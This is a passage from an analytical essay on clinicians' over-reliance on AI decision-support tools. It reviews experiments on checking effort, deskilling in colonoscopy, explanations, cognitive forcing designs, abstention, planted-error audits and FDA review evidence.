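An example with invented figures makes the second premise plausible. A hospital doctor receives 40 outputs in an eight-hour shift. At three minutes each, checking them all would take two hours, a quarter of her shift. If she can spare only 30 minutes, she can check ten outputs properly or spend 45 seconds on each of the 40. If each check took 20 seconds, she could finish them all in about 13 minutes. At ten minutes each, she would need almost seven hours.

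She could use her 30 minutes well if the wrong outputs looked suspicious. If two of the 40 were wrong but looked like the others, each would have a one-in-four chance of being among the ten she checked. Machine learning can produce such errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may confidently predict a low risk of cancer for a patient unlike those in its training data, and that a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

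The main evidence on the effort of checking automation comes from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review of experiments in medicine and in fields such as aviation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had generally believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera examined 890 papers and included 40, only six of them from health care. In every included study, participants were able both to do the task by hand and to check the automation.

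Lyell and Coiera rated each task for its verification complexity, which Jung and Salado describe as the number of information-processing steps the user must perform to check the automation. This number roughly measures how hard the automation is to check, but it does not capture how much skill each step needs. They also found automation bias in single tasks, which typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had high verification complexity.

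That pattern supports the argument, but it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. The review can suggest that people over-rely on automation more when checking is harder, but an experiment that varies the difficulty of checking is a better test.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran such an experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed drugs for invented patients, and each list included one drug that was unsafe for that patient. In some scenarios the alert system flagged the unsafe drug, in others it missed it and flagged a safe one instead, and in a control condition there were no alerts. Simple scenarios had three drugs and three other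 facts about the patient, while complex ones had eight drugs and nine other facts.

The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in a built-in drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses the software's logs of what the students opened, and its result is in the last row of this table.

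| | Simple scenarios | Complex scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug, without alerts | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed the unsafe drug, with wrong alerts | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Withheld the safe drug after a false alert | 69.2% | 64.2% |
| Share of task time spent in the drug reference | 33.6% | 19.5% |

The students spent a much smaller share of their time checking in complex scenarios. The median simple scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex one took 5 minutes 25 seconds, which implies about 55 and 63 seconds of reading, respectively. Reading time per drug therefore fell from about 18 seconds to 8. These estimates are rough because the shares cover only scenarios in which a student opened the reference. Still, the students seem to have spent nearly the same time checking three drugs as eight, much as the second premise predicts.

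But the students did not make significantly more of the errors that the argument predicts. None of the differences in error rates between simple and complex scenarios was statistically significant, and students were about as likely to open the entry for the drug that mattered in both. This is not very surprising for the false alerts, because an alert names one drug and a student could check it by opening one entry in either kind of scenario. The result for missed drugs is stronger evidence against the argument, because a student had to look up eight drugs in a complex scenario, instead of three in a simple one, to be sure of finding the unsafe one.

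An earlier analysis of the same experiment also found that students who missed unsafe drugs experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught them. They appear to have relaxed rather than been overwhelmed. This fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that reducing cognitive load might reduce automation bias, although students who checked less would have had less to think about.

The experiment tested only one kind of complexity, the number of facts to consider. The alerts came from simple rules, and the drug reference contained the right answer. The experiment therefore did not test whether doctors would defer more to an opaque model, or to a summary that would take an hour to check.

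### What happens to unchecked output

The third premise, that clinicians accept what they haven't checked, is false for many alerts. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* notes that clinicians often override them. When a doctor rejects alerts by default, alerts that are hard to check lead to under-reliance instead.

The default a clinician adopts probably depends on the tool's record and how it presents its output. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites research that found automation bias particularly pronounced under time pressure, in ambiguous cases and where the interface encouraged acceptance without a reason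 or an independent check. Acceptance is the default when a draft stays in the record unless the doctor changes it, and also when a tool shows no warning, since the doctor then has nothing to reject.

The premise also leaves out clinicians who check and still accept a wrong answer. In the prescribing experiment, when students opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9 per cent still withheld the safe drug. Students who avoided errors spent a larger share of their time reading, so a quick look may not have helped much. A record that a clinician opened the source is therefore weak evidence that she checked the recommendation.

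Clinicians may not notice when they have not checked well enough. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians considered difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

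The argument's conclusion is therefore too general, because there is no single threshold of complexity at which a tool becomes a decision-maker. In the time budget above, the software might control the outcome for the 30 patients whose outputs the doctor accepts unchecked, and only inform her decision for the other ten. Even among the 30, she keeps control wherever a bad recommendation would conflict with something she already knows.

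### Simple alerts, easy checks and better machines

Critics can reply that clinicians follow simple tools blindly too. The students withheld safe drugs because of false alerts that they could have checked in a minute. *Black Box Warning* reports a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing, and in 10 per cent of cases the error led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. A doctor trained to read heart tracings could have checked the reading against the tracing itself. Clinicians do not always check a tool's output even when checking is easy, so a hospital should not assume that its older, simpler tools are safe from over-reliance.

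These cases are consistent with the argument, which requires only that over-reliance gets worse as checking takes more effort. But they weaken it as an explanation. If clinicians often skip a check that takes a minute, much of their deference must come from something other than the effort of checking, such as trust in a tool that is usually right.

Developers can also make complex tools easier to check. A language model can link each statement in a summary to its source passage, and an image reader can outline the lesion. These features help clinicians check what the output contains, but not what it omits, such as an allergy left out of the summary or a tumour the image reader did not outline. A citation may also make wrong advice more persuasive, as Chanda's experiment suggested.

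Others accept that clinicians defer but deny that this is a fault. If the tool is more accurate than the clinician, and she cannot tell its good advice from its bad, she gets more answers right by always following it, as the accuracy formula showed. Spending two hours a day checking such a tool may also take a doctor's time from patients who need it.

If doctors follow a tool without checking, someone else, such as a regulator or a hospital committee, has to establish that it is accurate enough. The argument that doctors should defer to the tool is therefore hard to reconcile with an exemption that Congress based on the clinician's own review.

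Experiments could test which of these views is right. Researchers could give clinicians the same wrong recommendation under a time limit, with the contrary evidence randomly placed either one click away or deep in a long record. If clinicians over-rely on tools because checking takes effort, more of them should abandon right answers when the evidence is harder to reach. If the effort makes no difference, the critics who point to blind acceptance of simple alerts would have the better explanation. The prescribing experiment came closest to this test, and its error rates fit the critics' explanation better, but it used students and varied only the number of facts.

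Researchers could test whether a tool's complexity matters when its output takes the same effort to check. They could show radiologists the same marks on the same scans, telling half of them that a simple rule produced the marks and the other half that a neural network did. If only the effort of checking matters, both groups should accept the same number of wrong marks.

To test whether deference is reasonable, researchers can check whether clinicians follow a tool more often for the kinds of patient on whom it is more accurate. If clinicians instead follow it more often at the end of a shift, when it is no more accurate than at the start, fatigue is a more likely explanation than good judgment.

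### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

How hard it is to check a tool's output also depends on the clinician's skill, which may decline if software does part of her work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. An experienced endoscopist can quickly judge a marked spot, but to catch a polyp the software has missed, she must search the bowel wall without its help. Her unaided detection rate therefore measures her ability to catch the software's omissions.

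Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

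The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of patients they examined without AI afterwards. The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

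The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using the software. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The mix of patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but did not know why doctors had referred 37 per cent of the patients.

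The results with AI are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with AI. This was lower than their earlier rate without it, though the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had lost some skill and the software made up for only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their control groups had also been using it on other days. But the later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain why detection fell both with and without AI.

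The fall may also matter less to patients than readers might assume from the headline figure. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063). But advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change.

In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had reallocated their skill instead of losing it. An endoscopist who relies on AI to spot polyps might pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They thought this shift would become unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. This is possible, but the Polish study did not measure where doctors directed their attention. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described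 the work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A Norwegian trial from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), did not find the effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

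| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Unaided detection did not differ significantly between the first and last phases in either group. Pedersen and colleagues noted that they tested doctors after AI use had ended, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Any loss might therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish design is closer to ordinary practice, where a hospital keeps the software and doctors have to notice its errors while using it.

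The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses. It did not count smaller polyps, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But doctors may have improved through practice over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

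### Trainees who may never acquire the skill

Trainees who always work with AI may never develop the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists scanned less of the screen when AI was on. They infer that doctors may wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically, and worry that trainees will not learn to search the way a good endoscopist does.

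Direct evidence on trainees is scarce and does not confirm the worry. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with AI and those trained conventionally, and reported better quality measures after AI training. But the comparison was retrospective and involved six doctors, too few to separate the effect of training from differences between the people.

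The results for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors are only partly reassuring. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' unaided detection had hardly changed between their first phase and their last, which began about 17 months later on average. They might have improved over that time without AI, in which case the software could have slowed their learning. Or they might already have reached a plateau, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies.

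All of these doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and completed the trial's first phase without AI, so they had learned to search for polyps on their own. A doctor who trains with the software from the first day has no earlier unaided results for comparison. Her hospital would have to switch the software off for some of her examinations to find out whether she can catch the polyps it misses.

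## Whether explanations and other safeguards reduce over-reliance

Criterion 4 is based on the assumption that clinicians judge a recommendation better when they can see its basis. This requires them to follow the tool more selectively, correcting more of their own errors without abandoning more of their correct answers. If an explanation only makes them more willing to follow the tool, they will correct more errors but also abandon more correct answers.

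Whether that helps depends on how accurate the tool is. In the earlier example of the two hospitals, suppose an explanation adds 10 percentage points both to the share of her errors that the clinician corrects and to the share of her right answers that she abandons. She then gets about 10 more patients in 1,000 right where the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, but about 10 fewer where it is right 70 per cent of the time.

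### What each kind of explanation can reveal

| Explanation | What the clinician sees | An error it may expose | An error it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions | A heatmap laid over the scan | The model relied on an irrelevant area | The model misread the right area |
| Feature weights | Facts about the patient, ranked by estimated influence | A fact that is false or beside the point | A wrong conclusion from sensible facts |
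| Similar past cases | Earlier patients and what happened to them | Patients who obviously differ from this one | A difference that nobody recorded |
| Cited sources | Passages from guidelines or studies | A passage that contradicts the advice | A better source that the tool left out |
| Written reasoning | A step-by-step argument | A false statement or a bad inference | A reason that influenced the model but is not in the text |

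*Mask of Truth* explains that imaging models sometimes rely on irrelevant parts of a picture, and heatmaps can reveal this. But a heatmap only shows where the model found something. A bright patch over the lower lung is compatible with either pneumonia or fluid, and it doesn't show whether the model can tell them apart.

Feature weights have a similar limit. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations, warns that the main contributors to right and wrong predictions may overlap. For example, a model might give fever and low oxygen much the same weights when it correctly diagnoses pneumonia in one patient and when it wrongly diagnoses it in another who has a blood clot in the lung.

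Cited sources give clinicians useful evidence for judging whether an answer is right. In the study of CORA, the language-model system for skin conditions, Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each cited passage supported the system's answer. CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found at least one supporting passage, and 65.8 per cent of the time when they did not. But wrong answers could also seem well supported, since a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the drug suits the patient.

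### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its output. Researchers can test this by changing the factor the explanation names and checking whether the output changes. An explanation is persuasive if it makes the clinician more likely to accept the advice, and it can have either property without the other.

A model might predict that a patient has pneumonia because she is 84. A faithful explanation would cite her age, and her doctor would probably discount the prediction. A persuasive explanation might instead cite her fever, her cough and the shadow on her X-ray. The doctor could confirm all three signs without learning that the model would have made the same prediction without them.

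Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, cautioned against requiring after-the-fact explanations of neural networks, since the opaque model still makes the prediction. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they said such explanations give users "ersatz understanding". Simple models avoid this problem because the rule that produces the answer is also the explanation.

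Some evidence suggests that people respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations increased non-experts' self-reported trust in a language model's answers, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on AI, though the radiologists were largely unaware of this.

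### The Jabbour trial

In the best-known test of explanations on clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

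Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The 226 clinicians in one randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

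Baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The changes from it were as follows:

| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

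With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore found no reliable benefit from heatmaps, though it could not rule out that they undid more than half of the harm from the biased models.

The heatmaps did contain evidence of the fault. For patients over 80, they could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and is irrelevant to pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, infer that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and then discount the prediction. That is hard to work out from one highlighted X-ray, and many of these clinicians may never have learned how such heatmaps work.

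### Results since then

Later work on heatmaps has had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The literature as a whole is weak, as only eight of the studies in the review (15.7 per cent) were judged to be at low risk of bias.

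Written explanations are more promising, but mostly because they lead people to follow correct advice. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

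The most favourable clinical result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One randomly assigned group worked without AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more than those who saw only the diagnosis, and 9.7 points more than those who saw the list.

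Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their conclusion that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists to spot its errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of cases. Those who saw a diagnosis with only brief accompanying text did so in 25.0 to 30.6 per cent, depending on whether the text was right. Radiologists also accepted a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty (94.0 per cent) as when it was sound (90.8 per cent), which is hard to explain if they were judging the diagnosis by the reasoning.

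Part of the advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not. The reasoning format still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

The list of five did worst when the model was wrong, with radiologists giving its top diagnosis in 63.3 to 80.0 per cent of cases. These rates exaggerate the effect of the list because some radiologists would have made the same mistake without it, and the patients GPT-4 got wrong varied by format. Even so, the rates are hard to reconcile with FDA's 2022 argument that clinicians accept a single answer more readily than one of several.

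Explanations are probably also more useful to people with enough expertise to find the error themselves. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

Explanations often make clinicians more likely to follow advice, which improves diagnosis when the tool is accurate. But in Criterion 4, Congress was relying on clinicians to reject bad advice, and the experiments show little improvement in their ability to do so.

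### Ghassemi's "false hope" and the replies

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) anticipated much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argued that, for decisions about individual patients, existing methods were unlikely to bring the benefits that supporters of explainable AI expected: trust from health care staff, transparent decisions and less bias. Their reason was that an explanation can fail in the case where the clinician needs it. They preferred thorough validation of the model.

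Ghassemi still recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring AI systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Auditing is easier than judging a single case because an auditor can compare many explanations. With the biased pneumonia model, a doctor who sees one heatmap with a bright patch over a bone may think nothing of it, but an auditor who compares 2,000 heatmaps can see that the patch appears in nearly every patient over 80, and can then check directly whether the model's errors depend on age.

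In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept some of the criticism but argue that validation alone cannot keep people in control of AI. They have a point, but an explanation keeps the clinician in control only if it helps her recognise errors, and so far experiments have rarely found that it does.

Another reply is that hospitals should prefer models simple enough to need no separate explanation, even if they are less accurate. Suppose a simple tool is right 87 per cent of the time instead of 90, and the clinician still corrects 60 per cent of her errors when it is right. By the accuracy formula, she would do better with the simple tool if she abandoned fewer than about 20 per cent of her right answers when it was wrong, compared with 30 per cent for the more accurate tool. That improvement is plausible for a points-based score whose arithmetic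 she can follow, but it would not justify giving up a much more accurate image reader.

### Judging first and being made to think

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some, such as explanations and displays of the AI's certainty, are meant to help people understand the system and its reliability. Others push people to consider the evidence for themselves.

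The simplest safeguard is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the tool's. They can then compare the two, and the hospital has a record of which answers they changed. This protection is far from complete. In Chanda's study, the physicians all answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

This workflow may also reduce the use of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early, but did little once doctors had formed a hypothesis. But the physicians in Chanda's study adopted nearly two-thirds of CORA's useful corrections after committing to an answer. The 2026 trial mentioned earlier also found a benefit whether doctors consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion.

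The main drawback is the added time, because the clinician does the whole task before the software helps. In breast screening, this would cancel much of the saving that leads hospitals to buy the software. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a workflow designed to make more use of the clinician's initial assessment. The clinician and the AI each assessed the patient independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. A synthesis can direct the clinician's attention to the disagreements, but the clinician could defer to the AI's account of them as readily as to a diagnosis.

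*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that force users to think. The 199 participants were members of the public, not clinicians. They looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI helped them, and it identified this ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of pictures. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

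When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion from the start chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time. The forcing designs reduced this to 48 per cent and raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 27 per cent. Participants without AI answered 49 per cent of the same questions correctly, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

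The forcing designs made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with them and 56 per cent without. If participants did better when the AI was wrong and the same overall, they must have done a little worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that accuracy in those cases fell about five points, from 72 to 67 per cent. The designs therefore seem to have reduced over-reliance partly by making people use the AI less.

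Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from these designs on the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute. Clinicians may be more motivated than paid online participants, but they are busier. A 30-second wait on each of the 40 outputs in the earlier example would take 20 minutes of a doctor's shift.

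Showing several options is a gentler way to encourage physicians to think, but it did not work in the sepsis experiment. Sivaraman and colleagues expected the options to make physicians reason for themselves. Instead, plans the AI had mentioned made up 38.5 per cent of these physicians' choices, compared with 15.6 per cent of unaided physicians' choices, and there was no significant evidence that they distinguished good options from poor ones. When the AI wrongly advised against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing one of those treatments fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent. Several physicians complained about conflicting suggestions, and interpreting the AI's output may have distracted them from the patient.

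### Displayed uncertainty and tools that abstain

A tool can also show how likely it is to be wrong. This helps only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the answers it labels "80 per cent confident" are right. Calibration on average is not enough if the tool is overconfident about one group, such as patients with several diseases. Buçinca and colleagues included a comparison design that displayed the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. Participants did no better with this design than with an explanation alone.

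The accuracy ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* improved physicians' scores, perhaps because the ratings did not come from the model that gave the advice. The researchers calculated each rating, and the color of a traffic light shown with it, from the ratings of three language models from different families. They also told the physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests.

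Reading a traffic light takes seconds, so this safeguard is among the least time-consuming for clinicians. But the trial tested both cues together, so its results cannot show which one worked. The errors in the advice were deliberate, and other models may detect such errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models shared a mistake, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing. The overall score also does not distinguish between resisting bad advice better and using good advice more.

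A tool can also abstain, giving no advice when it is unsure. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of dividing chest X-rays between physicians and an AI model that looked for a severe lung injury. The model classified 84.7 per cent of the X-rays correctly, and the physicians 80.8 per cent. The best arrangement let the model decide when it was confident and passed the other X-rays to a physician. That arrangement is not a safeguard for decision support in the ordinary sense, however, because the software makes most of the decisions.

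When a support tool abstains, the clinician loses some good advice along with the bad. Suppose the tool that is right about 900 patients in 1,000 stays silent about 100 of the 1,000, and would have been right about 60 of those and wrong about 40. A clinician who is right about 80 per cent of these 100 patients alone would avoid about ten errors that bad advice would have caused, but miss about seven corrections. If the cases were also harder for her and she were right about only 60 per cent, abstention would leave her with about seven fewer right answers overall. Abstention also saves her no time, because she has to handle the uncertain cases alone. If the screen doesn't distinguish "unable to assess" from "nothing found", she may take silence as reassurance.

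### Training and planted errors

General training in AI does not reliably prevent over-reliance. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken an AI course, but they still did worse when given flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether physicians without the course would have done even worse. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than education about bias did.

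People may learn more from practicing with an AI tool than from a lecture. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. But a student can know that chatbots make mistakes without being able to identify which answer is wrong.

Training doctors in the known failures of one tool should be more selective. If an audit finds that a model over-diagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, the hospital can tell its doctors. They would then discount the prediction for those patients and keep using it for others, without having to interpret a heatmap. The training might take minutes, but finding the failure may first require thousands of cases. If an update later fixed the fault, the doctors' habit of discounting those predictions would become under-reliance.

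A hospital can test whether any of these measures works on its own staff by showing clinicians software output that is sometimes deliberately wrong. The clinicians first review records of past patients whose diagnosis is now certain and write down their own answers, then see the output. Because the cases are from past patients, nobody is treated based on a deliberate error.

Planting errors produces far more information than waiting for natural mistakes. In the earlier example, the software was wrong and the clinician right in at most seven or eight of 1,000 ordinary cases. If 30 clinicians each see ten planted errors and are right in about 80 per cent of those cases on their own, the hospital has 240 such cases. If the clinicians abandon their correct answers in 30 per cent of them, the margin of error on that figure is about six percentage points either way, or somewhat more because the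 same clinician's decisions tend to be similar.

The audit should include as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, since clinicians who expect planted errors may start rejecting good advice. Twenty cases at 106 seconds each, the median in the sepsis experiment, would take each clinician about 35 minutes. Researchers have mostly used planted errors to measure over-reliance, so it is uncertain whether audits also reduce it. They might if the hospital showed clinicians afterwards which errors they had missed. A second audit some months later, with new cases, would show whether clinicians had retained what they learned.

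## What FDA review tests, and what it leaves to the clinician

A hospital can run such an audit only on software it already has. If the software is a device that needs clearance or approval, FDA can ask the maker for evidence before any hospital buys it. The fullest account of what makers should send is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance FDA issued on 7 January 2025. The draft is not binding, and FDA's website still listed it as a draft in July 2026. But FDA based it partly on its experience reviewing such devices, so it is a reasonable guide to what reviewers look for.

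### What a maker submits

Submissions vary with the device, and reviewers can ask for more than the maker first sends. Five kinds of material bear on over-reliance:

| Material | Question it answers | Could it detect over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier device | Is the product substantially equivalent to one already on sale? | No |
| Accuracy of the software alone | How often does the output match the truth? | No, because no clinician takes part |
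| Reader study | Do clinicians do at least as well with the software as without it? | Yes, if the maker analyses the software's errors separately |
| Usability testing | Can users operate the software and understand its output? | Yes, if some of the outputs are wrong |
| Labelling | What does the user need to know? | No, it can only warn of the risk |

Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on comparison with an earlier device, called the predicate. A study reported by RAPS (2025) found that 877 of the 903 AI devices on FDA's list in August 2024 had been cleared this way. The predicate need not contain AI, as long as it has the same intended use and the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue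 that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. If nobody tested how clinicians responded to the first device, the makers of later devices may be able to show equivalence without testing it either.

The maker measures the accuracy of the software alone by running it on cases with a trustworthy diagnosis and counting the matches. FDA wants these cases to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different hospitals. It also asks for results by age, sex, race, disease severity and equipment, because good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in one group.

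Software that rejects difficult cases can look more accurate than it is. Suppose two phone apps each examine 1,000 photographs of skin. One rejects 200 as too poor to assess and is right about 736 of the rest, or 92 per cent. The other rejects 50 and is right about 836 of the rest, or 88 per cent. The first app scores higher but is right about 100 fewer photographs. FDA advises makers to repeat the calculation, counting every rejected case as an error. These tests can be demanding, and a tool that fails them is unsafe to follow. But even tools that pass will make errors, and the tests don't show how clinicians respond to those errors.

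### How a reader study works

The main evidence for imaging software that helps clinicians make decisions is typically a reader study. The manufacturer collects scans from patients whose diagnoses were established by biopsy or later follow-up. Clinicians similar to the intended users then read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, often several weeks apart so that they forget their first answers. Some may start with the software and others without it, so that practice does not favour either condition. The statistical analysis has to account for differences in the readers' skill and the scans' difficulty, or the result will look more certain than it is.

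FDA describes the aim as finding out whether users with the device "perform the same or better than the operator alone" or with another device. This is a question about the average. In the following invented study, ten radiologists read 200 scans, and the software is wrong about 20 of them:

| | Readings | Right without software | Right with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the software got right | 1,800 | 1,480 | 1,660 |
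| Scans the software got wrong | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| All scans | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,720 |

With the software, the radiologists' overall accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, which is a real benefit. Their accuracy rises by 10 points on the scans the software got right, but falls from 60 to 30 per cent on those it got wrong. If the maker reported only the bottom row, a hospital could not tell how much the benefit depends on the software's accuracy. If radiologists elsewhere behaved the same way, the benefit would disappear once the software was wrong about a quarter of the scans.

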